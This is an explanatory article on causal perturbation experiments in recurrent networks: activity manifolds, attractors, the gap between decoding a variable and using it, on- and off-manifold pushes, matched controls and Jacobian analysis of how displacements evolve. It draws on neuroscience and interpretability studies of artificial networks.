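# Perturbing recurrent network states on and off the activity manifold to test whether a concept is used

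## Recurrent states, activity manifolds and the gap between decoding and use

In a recurrent network, activity at each step depends on the network's previous activity as well as on new input. Much of the brain is recurrent, because neurons feed back onto one another. So are many artificial networks trained on tasks that require memory, such as navigating, timing an interval or weighing evidence before a choice. Researchers can often decode where an animal is, how much time has passed or which option it will pick from the activity of such a network, but that alone does not show that the network uses the decoded quantity. A perturbation experiment tests this directly by changing the activity to correspond to a different position, time or choice and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

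### The state and how it changes

The simplest artificial recurrent network follows one rule:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t))

Here h(t) is the state, the list of all units' activities at step t, and x(t) is the input at that step. W is a table of recurrent weights, and its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j drives unit i one step later. U holds the input weights. The function f acts on each unit separately and is usually a curve such as tanh, which keeps activity within bounds. Behaviour comes from the readout, the network's own mapping from state to output or action. In the simplest case the output is y(t) = C h(t), where C is another table of weights.

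Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained an agent to run along a simulated track, stop in a reward zone and carry on to the end. At each step, the agent receives four numbers: its speed, and yes-or-no signals for whether it is on the track, is in the reward zone and has received a reward. It then chooses to stop or go. On half of the trials the reward-zone signal is missing, so the agent can find the zone only by adding up its speed over time.

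Under the update rule, the past affects the future only through h. Anything the agent remembers about how far it has run must therefore be in the current state, and an experimenter who overwrites the state also overwrites that memory. This holds only roughly in a brain, because synapses and chemistry also carry history, and nobody knows the full W. Models of brain circuits usually express the same idea in continuous time. In *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), the rate of change of all the firing rates is a function of the current rates and the input.

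We can treat the state as a point in a space with one axis per unit. If three neurons fire one, two and zero spikes in a short window, the state is at (1, 2, 0), and the point traces a path as the firing changes. We can't picture a space with more than three axes, but distance, direction and projection work there as they do in three dimensions.

### Why activity fills so little of the space

During normal operation, the network never visits most points in this space. The activity manifold is the set of states it does visit, and it usually has far fewer dimensions than the full space. According to Vyas and colleagues, researchers can often reduce a recording of 100 neurons to ten or twenty dimensions and lose only about 5% of the variance.

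Activity occupies few dimensions partly because tasks are simple. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, point to the primary motor cortex, where millions of neurons interact to control the few muscles in a movement. Inputs also limit the dimension. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, proved that with a fixed starting state and no noise, if m numbers are enough to specify the whole time course of the input, the states lie on a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, the extra one being time. They count m as 1 for a standard timing task and 2 for standard working-memory and decision tasks. For navigation m is infinite, because speed and direction can change at every moment, so the theorem gives no bound and the limit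 has to come from inside the network. The network's wiring can provide one. If W has rank r, meaning that it can drive activity along only r independent directions, and there are d input channels, then the state stays mostly within r + d dimensions and decays quickly along the rest.

Low dimensionality does not by itself imply special organisation, though. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, found that networks with purely random connections match the dimensionality of recordings from primate motor cortex once the calculation allows for how short the recordings are. Cortical activity stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds and a reach lasts about a second, so one reach contains roughly ten independent snapshots, too few to reveal many dimensions even if they exist.

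The shape of the manifold matters as much as its dimension. A flat subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin, and the average of any two states on it is also on it. A curved manifold is approximately flat only within a small region. If a ring of states represents compass headings, the average of the north and south states is the centre of the ring, which represents no heading and which the network may never visit. An experimenter who moves the state in a straight line across the ring therefore takes it off the manifold between the two endpoints.

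Curvature also makes dimensions harder to count. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but its embedding dimension, the number of dimensions it needs to sit in, is at least two, and higher if the ring twists. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that the ring in the mouse head-direction system resembles a twisted elastic band, with an embedding dimension much larger than one. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) defines a manifold as flat if the two dimensions are equal and curved if the embedding dimension is larger. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions along which activity varies most, measures only the embedding dimension, which is an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) illustrates this with a curved potato snack, a two-dimensional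 surface that takes up three dimensions.

### Point, line and ring attractors

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Three attractor shapes come up repeatedly.

- **Point attractors** suit a choice. A network that has to settle on left or right can have one stable state for each option. In a premotor area of the mouse brain, activity during the delay before a two-way choice moves toward one of two such states.
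- **A line attractor** suits a remembered quantity. To hold your gaze at some angle, the brain has to keep a graded signal constant after the command that moved the eyes has ended. Each position along the line is one value, and the state stays where the last input left it.
- **A ring attractor** suits a heading, which returns to its starting value after a full turn. In the fruit fly the ring is visible in the anatomy: a bump of activity moves around a ring-shaped structure as the fly turns.

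Line attractors need careful tuning. For example, a single unit with h(t) = w h(t−1) and no input holds its value indefinitely when w = 1. After ten steps, the value falls to about 35% of the original with w = 0.9 and grows to 2.6 times the original with w = 1.1. Real networks only approximate the ideal, and the terms "line attractor" and "ring attractor" were long understood more intuitively than exactly. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) gives both terms precise mathematical definitions, using low-dimensional surfaces that attract nearby states in trained networks.

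The attractor and the activity manifold need not be the same set. In the track-running agent, Hawes and Nolan found a line attractor that preserved location during unrewarded stops. While the agent was moving, the network instead had a point attractor ahead of the agent's represented position, so the state kept moving toward it through states that were not themselves stable. Low-dimensional activity and a quick return after a disturbance also do not prove that a circuit has attractors of its own, because, as Khona and Fiete warn, a circuit that merely receives low-dimensional input from elsewhere can show both.

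### Why successful decoding does not show use

A decoder is a function that an experimenter fits to predict a variable v from the state h. A linear decoder uses a weighted sum plus a constant, v = d · h + b. The experimenter chooses the weights d and the constant b to fit some trials, then checks the predictions on others. In the track-running agent, a decoder given only the first two principal components recovers location accurately.

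An experimenter's decoder need not match the network's own readout. Jazayeri and Ostojic argue that there is no prior reason to assume that higher brain areas rely on the decoders that experimenters apply. A variable may be perfectly decodable along a direction in which changes of state do not alter the output (C δ = 0, in the notation above). Even then, the variable could affect the output a step later, because W can carry activity from that direction into one that does affect the readout. Neither decoding a variable nor inspecting C is therefore enough to show whether the network uses it.

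Here, a network uses a coordinate if changing the coordinate changes behaviour as its decoded meaning predicts, through the network's normal operation. A coordinate can be decoded even if the network doesn't use it, for at least three reasons.

**A decodable variable may be a by-product.** In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) simulated an untrained, randomly wired network and fed it irregular pulses at an average of either 8 or 16 per second. They scaled the pulses so that overall activity was the same at both rates. A linear classifier still told the two rates apart with 83% accuracy. Across different random networks, accuracy ranged from 69% to 86%, close to the 70% to 85% that experimenters had obtained from recordings in rodent parietal cortex. The simulated network had no task or behaviour, so it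 could not have been using the category for anything. In trained networks, too, a decodable property may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes as leftover information from earlier processing.

**The decoded variable may only be correlated with the one the network uses.** At a steady speed, distance along a track and time since the start rise together. A network that only counted time steps would stop in the right place, and a decoder for location would work well on it. Hawes and Nolan therefore tested their agents at speeds outside the training range, where a step-counter would stop in the wrong place. The agents still stopped in the right place, which is good evidence that they track distance. It does not show that they use the decoded coordinate to decide when to stop, and Hawes and Nolan call their evidence up to that stage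 correlative.

**The decoder may do the computing itself.** Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could in principle recover an object's identity from the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, add that a sufficiently flexible decoder can memorise random labels. The usual remedy is to allow only linear decoders. This helps less than it seems to, because downstream processing in brains and artificial networks is often nonlinear, and a linear decoder can just as easily pick up by-products and correlates.

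These gaps do appear in practice. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which the category of an object is decodable across much of the visual system, while only a subset of those signals predicts how people categorise. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small recurrent model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by refining an internal state. Linear decoders recovered facts such as rule violations from that state with about 90% accuracy. Removing the decoders' directions did no more damage than removing random ones, although erasing the whole high-level state at every step lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 19.3%. So the state matters, but the decoded directions are not a special handle on it. (A null result of this kind is not proof of disuse, because the same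 information may have copies along other directions.)

A direction can also have a strong effect on a model while being a poor decoder. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that is not recurrent in the sense used here. Intervening on one direction had an effect 38 standard deviations beyond that of random directions of equal length. The same direction decoded which of two tasks the model was doing with 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so a search for the most decodable direction would have missed it.

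### What randomising a variable buys

More or better decoding cannot close this gap, because the question is causal. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, argue that causal inference rests on randomisation, which means setting a variable's value independently of everything else. If a coin flip decides whether the location coordinate is pushed forward or back, then speed, elapsed time and whatever else normally varies with location are the same on average in both groups of trials, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the push.

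The causal claims an experiment can support depend on which variable the experimenter randomised, however sophisticated the equipment. In one of their examples, a marmoset judges where a sound comes from while the experimenter varies the source at random and records from the animal's auditory pathway. This establishes that the sound causally affects both the neurons and the behaviour. The link between the neurons and the behaviour remains a correlation, because nobody set the neurons' activity independently.

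Direct stimulation moves this boundary but doesn't remove it. If an experimenter randomises the activity of neurons in area A that project to area B, and sees changes in both B and the animal's behaviour, this shows that A influences both. It doesn't show that B influences behaviour, because A may have affected behaviour by another route. Randomisation separates the targeted variable from its usual causes but leaves all of its effects in place, so those effects can be correlated without one causing another.

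In a recurrent network, a push to the state also affects later states. A small change δ at step t becomes roughly Wδ, rescaled by the slope of f, at the next step, and generally points in a different direction. An experimenter who shifts the location coordinate may therefore also shift a speed signal one step later, and that may be why the agent stops. In an artificial network, the experimenter can at least control the initial push fully by setting every unit, but with electrodes or light in a living brain, even the push's initial direction is uncertain.

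A test for use therefore needs a perturbation, a specific prediction and a fair control. The experimenter picks a coordinate, say location along the track, and changes its value while keeping the state on the manifold. Before looking at the result, the experimenter writes down what the network does when that value arises naturally. For example, if the new location is inside the reward zone, the agent should stop. The control is a set of changes of the same length that take the state off the manifold, many of which fade within a few steps because of the network's dynamics, not because of what they mean. If the change in location produces the predicted stop and the off-manifold changes do not, the result favours the view that the network uses the coordinate. Other combinations of results need more careful interpretation. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout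 in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for recurrent networks that simulate an environment. A single edit to the state must launch the intended trajectory, not just alter the immediate readout, and the result must differ from that of no edit, a random edit and an edit toward the wrong target.

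## Setting up the test: the prediction, the manifold and the directions

A test of whether a network uses a concept needs a precise prediction before anyone perturbs the network, because a vague one fits almost any result. For example, "the agent uses its location coordinate" could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims about one coordinate

In the track-running agent's task, the track is 200 units long and the reward zone runs from 95 to 105. The weakest claim about the agent's location coordinate is that it is decodable, which a decoder's accuracy on fresh trials can show. A stronger claim is that the coordinate has influence, meaning that changing it experimentally also changes the agent's stopping and going in some way. Sufficiency is stronger still, and means that setting the coordinate to 100 makes the agent stop wherever it really is. Necessity is a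 separate claim, that the agent can't stop in the right place without the coordinate.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formalizes the gap between decodability and influence. The notation do(M = m) means that an experimenter sets the variable M to the value m rather than observing that value. M has no influence if the output has the same probabilities under do(M = m₁) and do(M = m₂) for every pair of values. This can be true even when a readout recovers M from the representation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found gaps in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, overwriting activity at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although decoders recovered little about the count from that activity. In the final layer, activity at those positions predicted the count accurately, but overwriting it no longer affected the answer.

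Neuroscientists can partly distinguish information that is used from information that is only present, without a perturbation, by measuring intersection information. This measure, which the toolbox *MINT* computes, counts only the part of the neural information that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. It is a sensible way to pick coordinates to perturb, but it is still only correlational.

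As *Consilience in Causation* points out, a cause can be sufficient for an effect that other causes could also have produced, or necessary for an effect that it produces only some of the time. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity in recurrent networks that choose actions. From a cold start, the agents typically took about 250 steps to converge. Starting them from a state saved after an earlier convergence cut this to about 50. The experimenters then kept only the top dimensions of the saved state, as ranked by canonical correlation analysis (a method that finds matching directions in two sets of data), and randomised the rest. The agents still took about 50 steps, so the top dimensions were sufficient for the speed-up. Randomising the top dimensions and keeping the rest brought the figure back to about 250, so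 the top dimensions were also necessary. These agents did about as well as agents starting cold, and a disabled network should do worse, which suggests that the randomising removed information rather than disabling the network.

According to *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), damage after removing a component does not reveal what information the component carries or why the network needs it. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately because it also disturbs downstream circuits, while birds with a permanent lesion there recover after a while. A network may also use a component that isn't necessary, since it may hold a second copy of its location.

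A concept is used, in the sense meant here, if behaviour changes as the decoded meaning predicts. This is closest to sufficiency, so the prediction should specify which way behaviour will change and by how much. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance where and when an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. If the network keeps the new value, moving the location coordinate forward by 10 units should make the agent stop about 10 units early, and moving it back by 10 should make the agent stop about 10 units late. The decoded speed should not change. Predicting only that the agent will stop somewhere else is much weaker, because almost any damage to the network would have that effect.

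### Where the state lands and what the behaviour does

Jazayeri and Afraz lay out the possible results geometrically. They use a space of neural states and a space of behaviour, which has one axis per measured variable, such as choice, speed or reaction time. The behavioural manifold is the set of combinations of these variables that occur without any perturbation. Ordinary recordings show which part of the neural manifold corresponds to which part of the behavioural manifold, and the prediction is based on this correspondence.

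In this scheme, the experimenter moves the state to the same target from several starting points. The effect is selective if behaviour converges on what normally accompanies that target. It is non-selective if behaviour stays within its normal range but doesn't converge, for example if every push only lengthens the reaction time. Behaviour may also stay the same, or it may leave the behavioural manifold, meaning that the animal or agent does something it never does naturally.

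| Effect on behaviour | Push lands on the neural manifold | Push lands off the neural manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | The recorded neurons contain what drives the behaviour; a smaller set may be enough | The same, and the off-manifold part of the push did not matter |
| Non-selective | No evidence of use yet; the relevant dimensions may lie outside the recorded set | The push may have engaged pathways that the task does not normally use |
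| None | The coordinate is a by-product, or control needs other or more neurons | Very little follows |
| Never seen naturally | The push may have the wrong timing, or may clash with unrecorded neurons | The push has probably engaged extraneous pathways |

Jazayeri and Afraz work out the selective and null cases in the most detail, and the other entries are less precise. Jazayeri and Afraz also use the on-manifold results to choose which neurons to test next. After a success, the experimenter repeats the test on fewer neurons until control fails, since some of the original neurons may have been unnecessary. After a null result, the experimenter tests more neurons or different ones.

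A selective effect from an off-manifold push can be more informative than one from an on-manifold push, because it also rules out some dimensions as necessary for the effect. For example, electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes of light, a sign that the activity is unnatural. Strong enough stimulation still triggers a reflexive orienting movement toward the flash, so that movement can't depend on every dimension of natural activity there. Other off-manifold pushes produce stranger results. When experimenters stimulated single cone cells in the retina, a finer pattern than the eye ever receives naturally, people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never experienced. Someone who began studying colour vision with this experiment might have missed the basic fact that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

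Jazayeri and Afraz rank a null result from an off-manifold perturbation among the least informative results. Anyone who concludes from a null that "X does not influence behaviour" tacitly assumes that the experiment put X into states the system actually visits. If it didn't, the null could mean that the area is irrelevant, that the experimenter controlled too few dimensions, or that the perturbation missed the relevant pattern even though it involved the right neurons. Their example is the premotor cortex of the mouse, where the two hemispheres are tightly coupled and either can compensate for the other. Silencing the area on one side had no effect on how well its activity distinguished upcoming movements, which could be mistaken for evidence that one side isn't needed. Silencing both sides disrupted that activity badly, even after the experimenters accounted for the larger volume of silenced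 tissue.

Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, are more positive about leaving the manifold. They note that electrical or optical stimulation usually pushes activity off the manifold unless the experimenter designs it not to, and that such stimulation can still reveal dynamics in unexplored dimensions. The two views are compatible, because an off-manifold push can help show how a circuit responds and still be poor evidence that the circuit doesn't use something.

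### Whose manifold, and at what moment

A push can be on the manifold of the recorded neurons but off the manifold of the whole system. Suppose that neuron 1 always fires as much as neurons 2 and 3 together, so (3, 1, 2) and (5, 2, 3) are both natural states. An experimenter who records only neurons 2 and 3 moves them from (1, 2) to (2, 3), which is a natural pair. Neuron 1 is still at 3, so the full state is now (3, 2, 3), which never occurs. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that, in this sense, every perturbation of a subset is off-manifold for the larger system. This is partly intended, since the experimenter wants to break the link between the chosen neurons and everything else. Jazayeri and Afraz compare it to turning one cogwheel in a clock, where the wheel's atoms have to move together but the wheel as a whole has to move independently of the rest. Anyone who calls a push "on-manifold"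 therefore has to specify which units they mean. In an artificial network these can be all the units, but a brain recording usually covers a small fraction of the local circuit.

Time raises a similar problem. Suppose a trial normally runs through states A1, A2, A3 and so on, and a perturbation moves the network from A3 straight to A10. By the plain definition, this jump is on-manifold because A10 is a natural state. But the network never normally makes that jump, and Jazayeri and Afraz prefer to add time as an extra axis, with a separate manifold at each moment, which makes the jump off-manifold. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) note in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* that experimenters usually estimate the manifold from correlations between neurons, which discards some of the information about the order and direction in which the states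 occur. They suggest distinguishing "on-dynamics" from "off-dynamics" perturbations, but leave the exact definition to future work.

The stricter definition is useful, but it can make a test impossible. If the agent always ran at the same speed, each moment would have only one natural location, so every change of location would count as off-manifold and no on-manifold push could separate location from elapsed time. Building variation in speed into the task before fitting anything solves this, because many locations are then natural at the same moment. A push that breaks the normal timing can also be informative when its effect is selective. In songbirds, cooling a premotor area called HVC slowed the song without changing its overall profile, although each pattern of activity was still a natural one.

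### Ways of fitting the manifold

Principal components are orthogonal to one another. If the first K are the columns of a table V, and μ is the mean state, the coordinates of a state are

z = Vᵀ(h − μ)

and the way back to a full state is h = Vz + μ. Hawes and Nolan used this return route to clamp the agent's components. If K is smaller than the number of units, going back this way discards everything the K components miss. An experimenter who wants to change some coordinates and leave the rest of the state alone can add only the difference, h′ = h + V(z′ − z).

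Principal components preserve variance, which isn't necessarily related to what the network does. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) found that in motor cortex, the directions that best decode movement are only weakly correlated with the leading components. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studied model networks that hold a stimulus in memory while keeping total activity low, and found that the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output.

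Coding dimensions start from the task instead. For a left-or-right choice, the experimenter subtracts the mean state on right trials from the mean state on left trials and scales the result to length one. Call this direction q. The coordinate is q · h, and setting it to a value a gives

h′ = h + (a − q · h) q

Everything orthogonal to q stays the same. This preserves the difference between conditions but ignores the variation within them, some of which may matter. To study that variation, the experimenter can remove the coding dimensions from the data and run principal component analysis on the remainder, which gives the residual dimensions.

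Pushing along a decoder's weights can change more than the decoded variable, because the weights describe how to read the variable from activity, not how activity changes with it. Suppose unit 1 carries a signal plus unrelated fluctuation, s + n, and unit 2 carries only the fluctuation, n. The perfect decoder for s is unit 1 minus unit 2, with weights (1, −1). But when s alone rises, the state moves along (1, 0). A push along (1, −1) raises s but also lowers n, and either change could alter behaviour.

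A curve or surface suits a manifold that bends. For the agent, the simplest method is to average the states at each location and draw a smooth curve g through the averages, so that g(60) is the typical state at 60 units. When no measured variable labels positions on the surface in advance, researchers often train an autoencoder, a pair of networks, one of which compresses the state into a few coordinates while the other rebuilds the state from them. *Model Predictive Control of the Neural Manifold* (Fehrman and Meliza, 2024) used a variant of this on a simulated network of spiking neurons, because linear methods miss curvature.

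They also distinguish two views of a manifold, which differ in how the coordinates z map back to the neural activity x. In the generative view, x = Fz + noise, the coordinates produce the activity, so the model includes the mapping from z to x. In the descriptive view, z = Gx, the coordinates only summarize the activity. Many states share the same z, so an experimenter needs a rule for choosing which one to impose. The study of recurrent policies used the pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest state vector with the desired coordinates when a solution exists. This choice is convenient, but the resulting state is not guaranteed to be natural.

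A well-fitted map doesn't remove the problem, because coordinates that each occur naturally can form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the right edge, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of a state at the top, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They show that swapping coordinates between natural states will eventually produce unnatural ones unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the axes.

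### How the task changes what counts as natural

The manifold depends on which conditions the experimenter fits it to. At the speeds used in training, Hawes and Nolan's agent needed only the first 15 principal components to collect more than 99% of its rewards, but at new speeds it needed more than 35. The loop that encodes location in the first two components looked much the same at every speed. An experimenter who fitted the manifold only to trials at the training speeds would therefore have captured the location loop but counted as off-manifold some of the activity the agent needs at other speeds.

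Adding tasks generally makes the manifold larger, and Jazayeri and Afraz recommend it because a larger manifold is easier to hit. But it also makes the "on-manifold" label less demanding. If an experimenter pools the running task with three unrelated ones, a push during running may land on a state that occurs naturally only in one of the others, and the resulting behaviour would be weak evidence about how the agent runs the track. A reasonable approach is to fit the manifold to all the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold, and only those.

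Inputs need the same care, because a natural state can be paired with an unnatural input. Suppose the experimenter sets the agent's location to 40 while it receives the reward-zone signal natural for location 100. This combination never occurs in training, so the result shows how the network resolves a conflict between memory and cue, not whether it uses the memory when no cue is available. Trials without the signal test that more cleanly.

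### Tangent and normal directions

At any point on a smooth manifold, tangent directions run along it and normal directions point away from it. If the experimenter has a fitted curve g, the tangent at z comes from two nearby points:

t = g(z + ε) − g(z − ε), scaled to length one

A surface with K coordinates has K tangent directions at each point. If the columns of a matrix U are an orthonormal set of these directions, any push δ splits into a tangent part, UUᵀδ, and a normal part, δ − UUᵀδ. Without a fitted surface, the experimenter can estimate these directions by running principal component analysis on the natural states nearest to the current one. Grant and colleagues do this and keep enough components to explain at least 95% of the variance among those states.

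For example, the manifold might be a ring of radius 1 in the plane of the first two axes of a larger space. At the state (1, 0), the tangent is (0, 1). The normal directions include (1, 0), which points away from the centre, and every axis outside the plane. These two kinds of normal direction make different controls. A push toward or away from the centre stays in the plane of the first two principal components and only changes the size of the pattern, whereas a push out of the plane creates a pattern that natural activity doesn't contain.

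The tangent approximates the ring only near the point where they touch. A push of length s along it lands at (1, s), which is √(1 + s²) − 1 away from the ring. This distance is about 0.005 for s = 0.1, which is small enough to ignore, but 0.41 for s = 1, which is large for a push meant to stay on the manifold. Larger moves have to follow the curve itself, for instance by jumping to g(z′) or by tracing a geodesic, the shortest path within the manifold.

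### Matching sizes and checking the distance

A tangent push and a normal push are comparable only if they are equally strong. Strength can be measured by the length of the change the network actually undergoes, which may differ from the planned change. Hawes and Nolan's agent has rectified units, whose activity is never negative, so a push that would make some units negative either creates an impossible state or, if the experimenter clips them at zero, ends up shorter than planned. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) handles this for interventions on language models by measuring the length of the difference between the original and altered activity. The lengths of two interventions must agree to within 0.1% before they enter a matched comparison. Failures are left out of the comparison but included in the count of attempts, so readers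 can see how many there were.

Pushes of equal length can still differ in size relative to the activity's usual variation. If activity has a standard deviation of 5 along a tangent direction and 0.1 along a normal direction, a push of length 1 is 0.2 standard deviations in the first case and 10 in the second. Matching the pushes in standard deviations avoids this, but then the normal push is fifty times shorter than the tangent push and might have no effect for that reason alone. It makes sense to report both versions.

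Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match a functional effect instead. They work with language models and measure how far a push changes the model's output probabilities on neutral text unrelated to the behaviour under test. For a small push of size c along a direction v, this change is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. If vᵀFv is 100 times larger for one direction than for another, that direction needs a push one tenth as long to have the same κ. The approach suits a comparison between directions that all affect the output. It works less well for off-manifold directions in a recurrent network, because if the output barely responds to a direction, matching κ requires an enormous push.

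The experimenter then has to check where the state landed. Grant and colleagues use several measures:

- The local tangent residual is the distance from the new state to the flat approximation of the manifold around a natural state, taking whichever natural state gives the smallest distance.
- The local reconstruction error is what remains after rebuilding the new state as a weighted mix of its natural neighbours.
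- A density score estimates how common states like the new one are, although density estimates become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows.
- The earth mover's distance compares two whole sets of states by the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two samples of natural states also differ from each other. Grant and colleagues computed the same distance between natural sets and found that three common ways of intervening on language models all produce larger distances. Hawes and Nolan made a similar check on their clamped agent. Its activity stayed on the original manifold, and each unit stayed within its usual range. For contrast, they multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, which drove the activity far off the manifold.

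### Why random pushes miss

The most common control is a push of the same length in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, such a push is almost entirely off-manifold, for a simple reason. Let r be a random vector of length one in N dimensions. Its squared entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each squared entry averages 1/N. Now take a subspace with K dimensions and rotate the axes so that K of them span it. The squared length of r's projection onto the subspace is the sum of K of those entries, which averages K/N. The projection therefore has a typical length of

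√(K/N)

With K = 10 and N = 1000 this gives 0.1, so a typical random push has only a tenth of its length, and 1% of its squared length, in the subspace. Fewer than one random direction in 50,000 has a projection longer than 0.2. To move the state by one unit within the subspace, a typical random push has to be ten units long, and it also moves the state by about 9.95 units in directions outside the subspace. The projection onto directions tangent to the manifold is usually even smaller, because K counts the dimensions of the flat subspace that contains the manifold. If the manifold is a curve, only one direction at each point is tangent to it, and the typical projection onto that direction is 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

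The cosine between two unit vectors is the signed length of one's projection onto the other, so for a random direction in N dimensions it should have a standard deviation of 1/√N. Luo and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-14B, a language model. Across 320 random directions, the cosine with the direction they were testing had a standard deviation of 0.014, which matches the formula for about 5,000 dimensions. When they drew random directions only from the top eight principal components, the standard deviation rose to 0.34, close to 1/√8.

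This limits what a random control can show. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took language models that grade text and pushed their internal states along a chosen direction, which raised their scores. Random pushes of the same length lowered the scores in all 20 runs on other kinds of task, so not every push of that size raises the score. But because random pushes mostly just damage the computation, this comparison can't show that the chosen direction is better than other natural ones.

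Stricter controls are based on natural activity. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compares several, including random directions with the same correlations as real activity and the difference between two real states. It also notes that pushing the current state toward another state partly subtracts the current state, so some of the effect may come from weakening what was already there. Using the difference between two other real states avoids this.

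The result can depend on how strict the control is. Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make the model less inclined to agree with users regardless of the facts, and it shifted their measure of this tendency by 4.23. The 95th percentile of the effect was 2.35 for fully random directions, 3.84 for random directions within the top eight components, and 4.12 for directions built from the same examples as the real one but with randomly flipped signs. Four of the 320 sign-flipped directions had a larger effect than the real one, enough for it to fail the comparison at the level Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four had a cosine above 0.80 with the real direction, so they were partly copies of it. A report of the result should therefore include the similarity between each control and the tested direction. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) defines a quantity as causal only if an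 edit along its direction changes the answer by more than matched controls do.

For the track-running agent, a good control is a move along the manifold of the same length as the test move, but between two locations that call for the same action. A move from 40 to 60 works because the agent should keep going at both locations. The test and the control then both land on natural states, but differ in whether the new location calls for a different action.

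The formula also assumes that a perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction. This is roughly true when a random number generator chooses the direction, but often false for electrical stimulation, because neurons with similar preferences sit close together in some parts of the brain. In area MT, which responds to visual motion, neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions of movement, so a current that excites all of them pushes the state roughly along a natural dimension. Jazayeri and Afraz credit this clustering for the success of an early experiment in which crude electrical stimulation of MT showed that the area has a causal role in motion perception.

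## How a recurrent network responds when its state is displaced

Two pushes of equal length can affect the same network very differently. One may vanish within a few steps, while the other shifts the output for the rest of the trial. The recurrent weights largely determine which happens, and linear algebra is enough to predict it for small pushes.

### Following a small displacement

A recurrent network updates its state by the rule h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)). If two copies of the network receive the same inputs and one copy's state is displaced by a small amount d, their states differ by approximately Jd after one step. J is the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which unit i's next activity changes with unit j's current activity. For the simple update rule used so far, J is W with each row multiplied by the slope of f at the corresponding unit's current input.

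The Jacobian depends on the state, so a network in motion has a different one at every step, and the displacement after k steps is roughly J_k ⋯ J_2 J_1 d. Near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, the Jacobian is nearly constant and the displacement is approximately

J^k d

An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks, without turning, by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. After k steps, a displacement along an eigenvector is λ^k times its original size, so λ works like the weight w in the single-unit example of a line attractor. The time constant, τ = 1/|ln|λ||, is the number of steps a displacement takes to fall to about 37% of its original size, which is about a hundred steps for λ = 0.99.

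In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied networks trained to judge whether a review is positive or negative. They searched numerically for states that barely change without input, found about 500, and computed the Jacobian at each to see how small displacements evolve. In an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps) trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest were faster. An average review has about 175 words, so a displacement at the first word can last to the end along only a few directions.

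The linear approximation had an error of around 10% over a single step, and these errors accumulated, so its trajectory drifted away from the true one. It is therefore better at identifying which directions persist than at predicting the exact state a hundred steps later.

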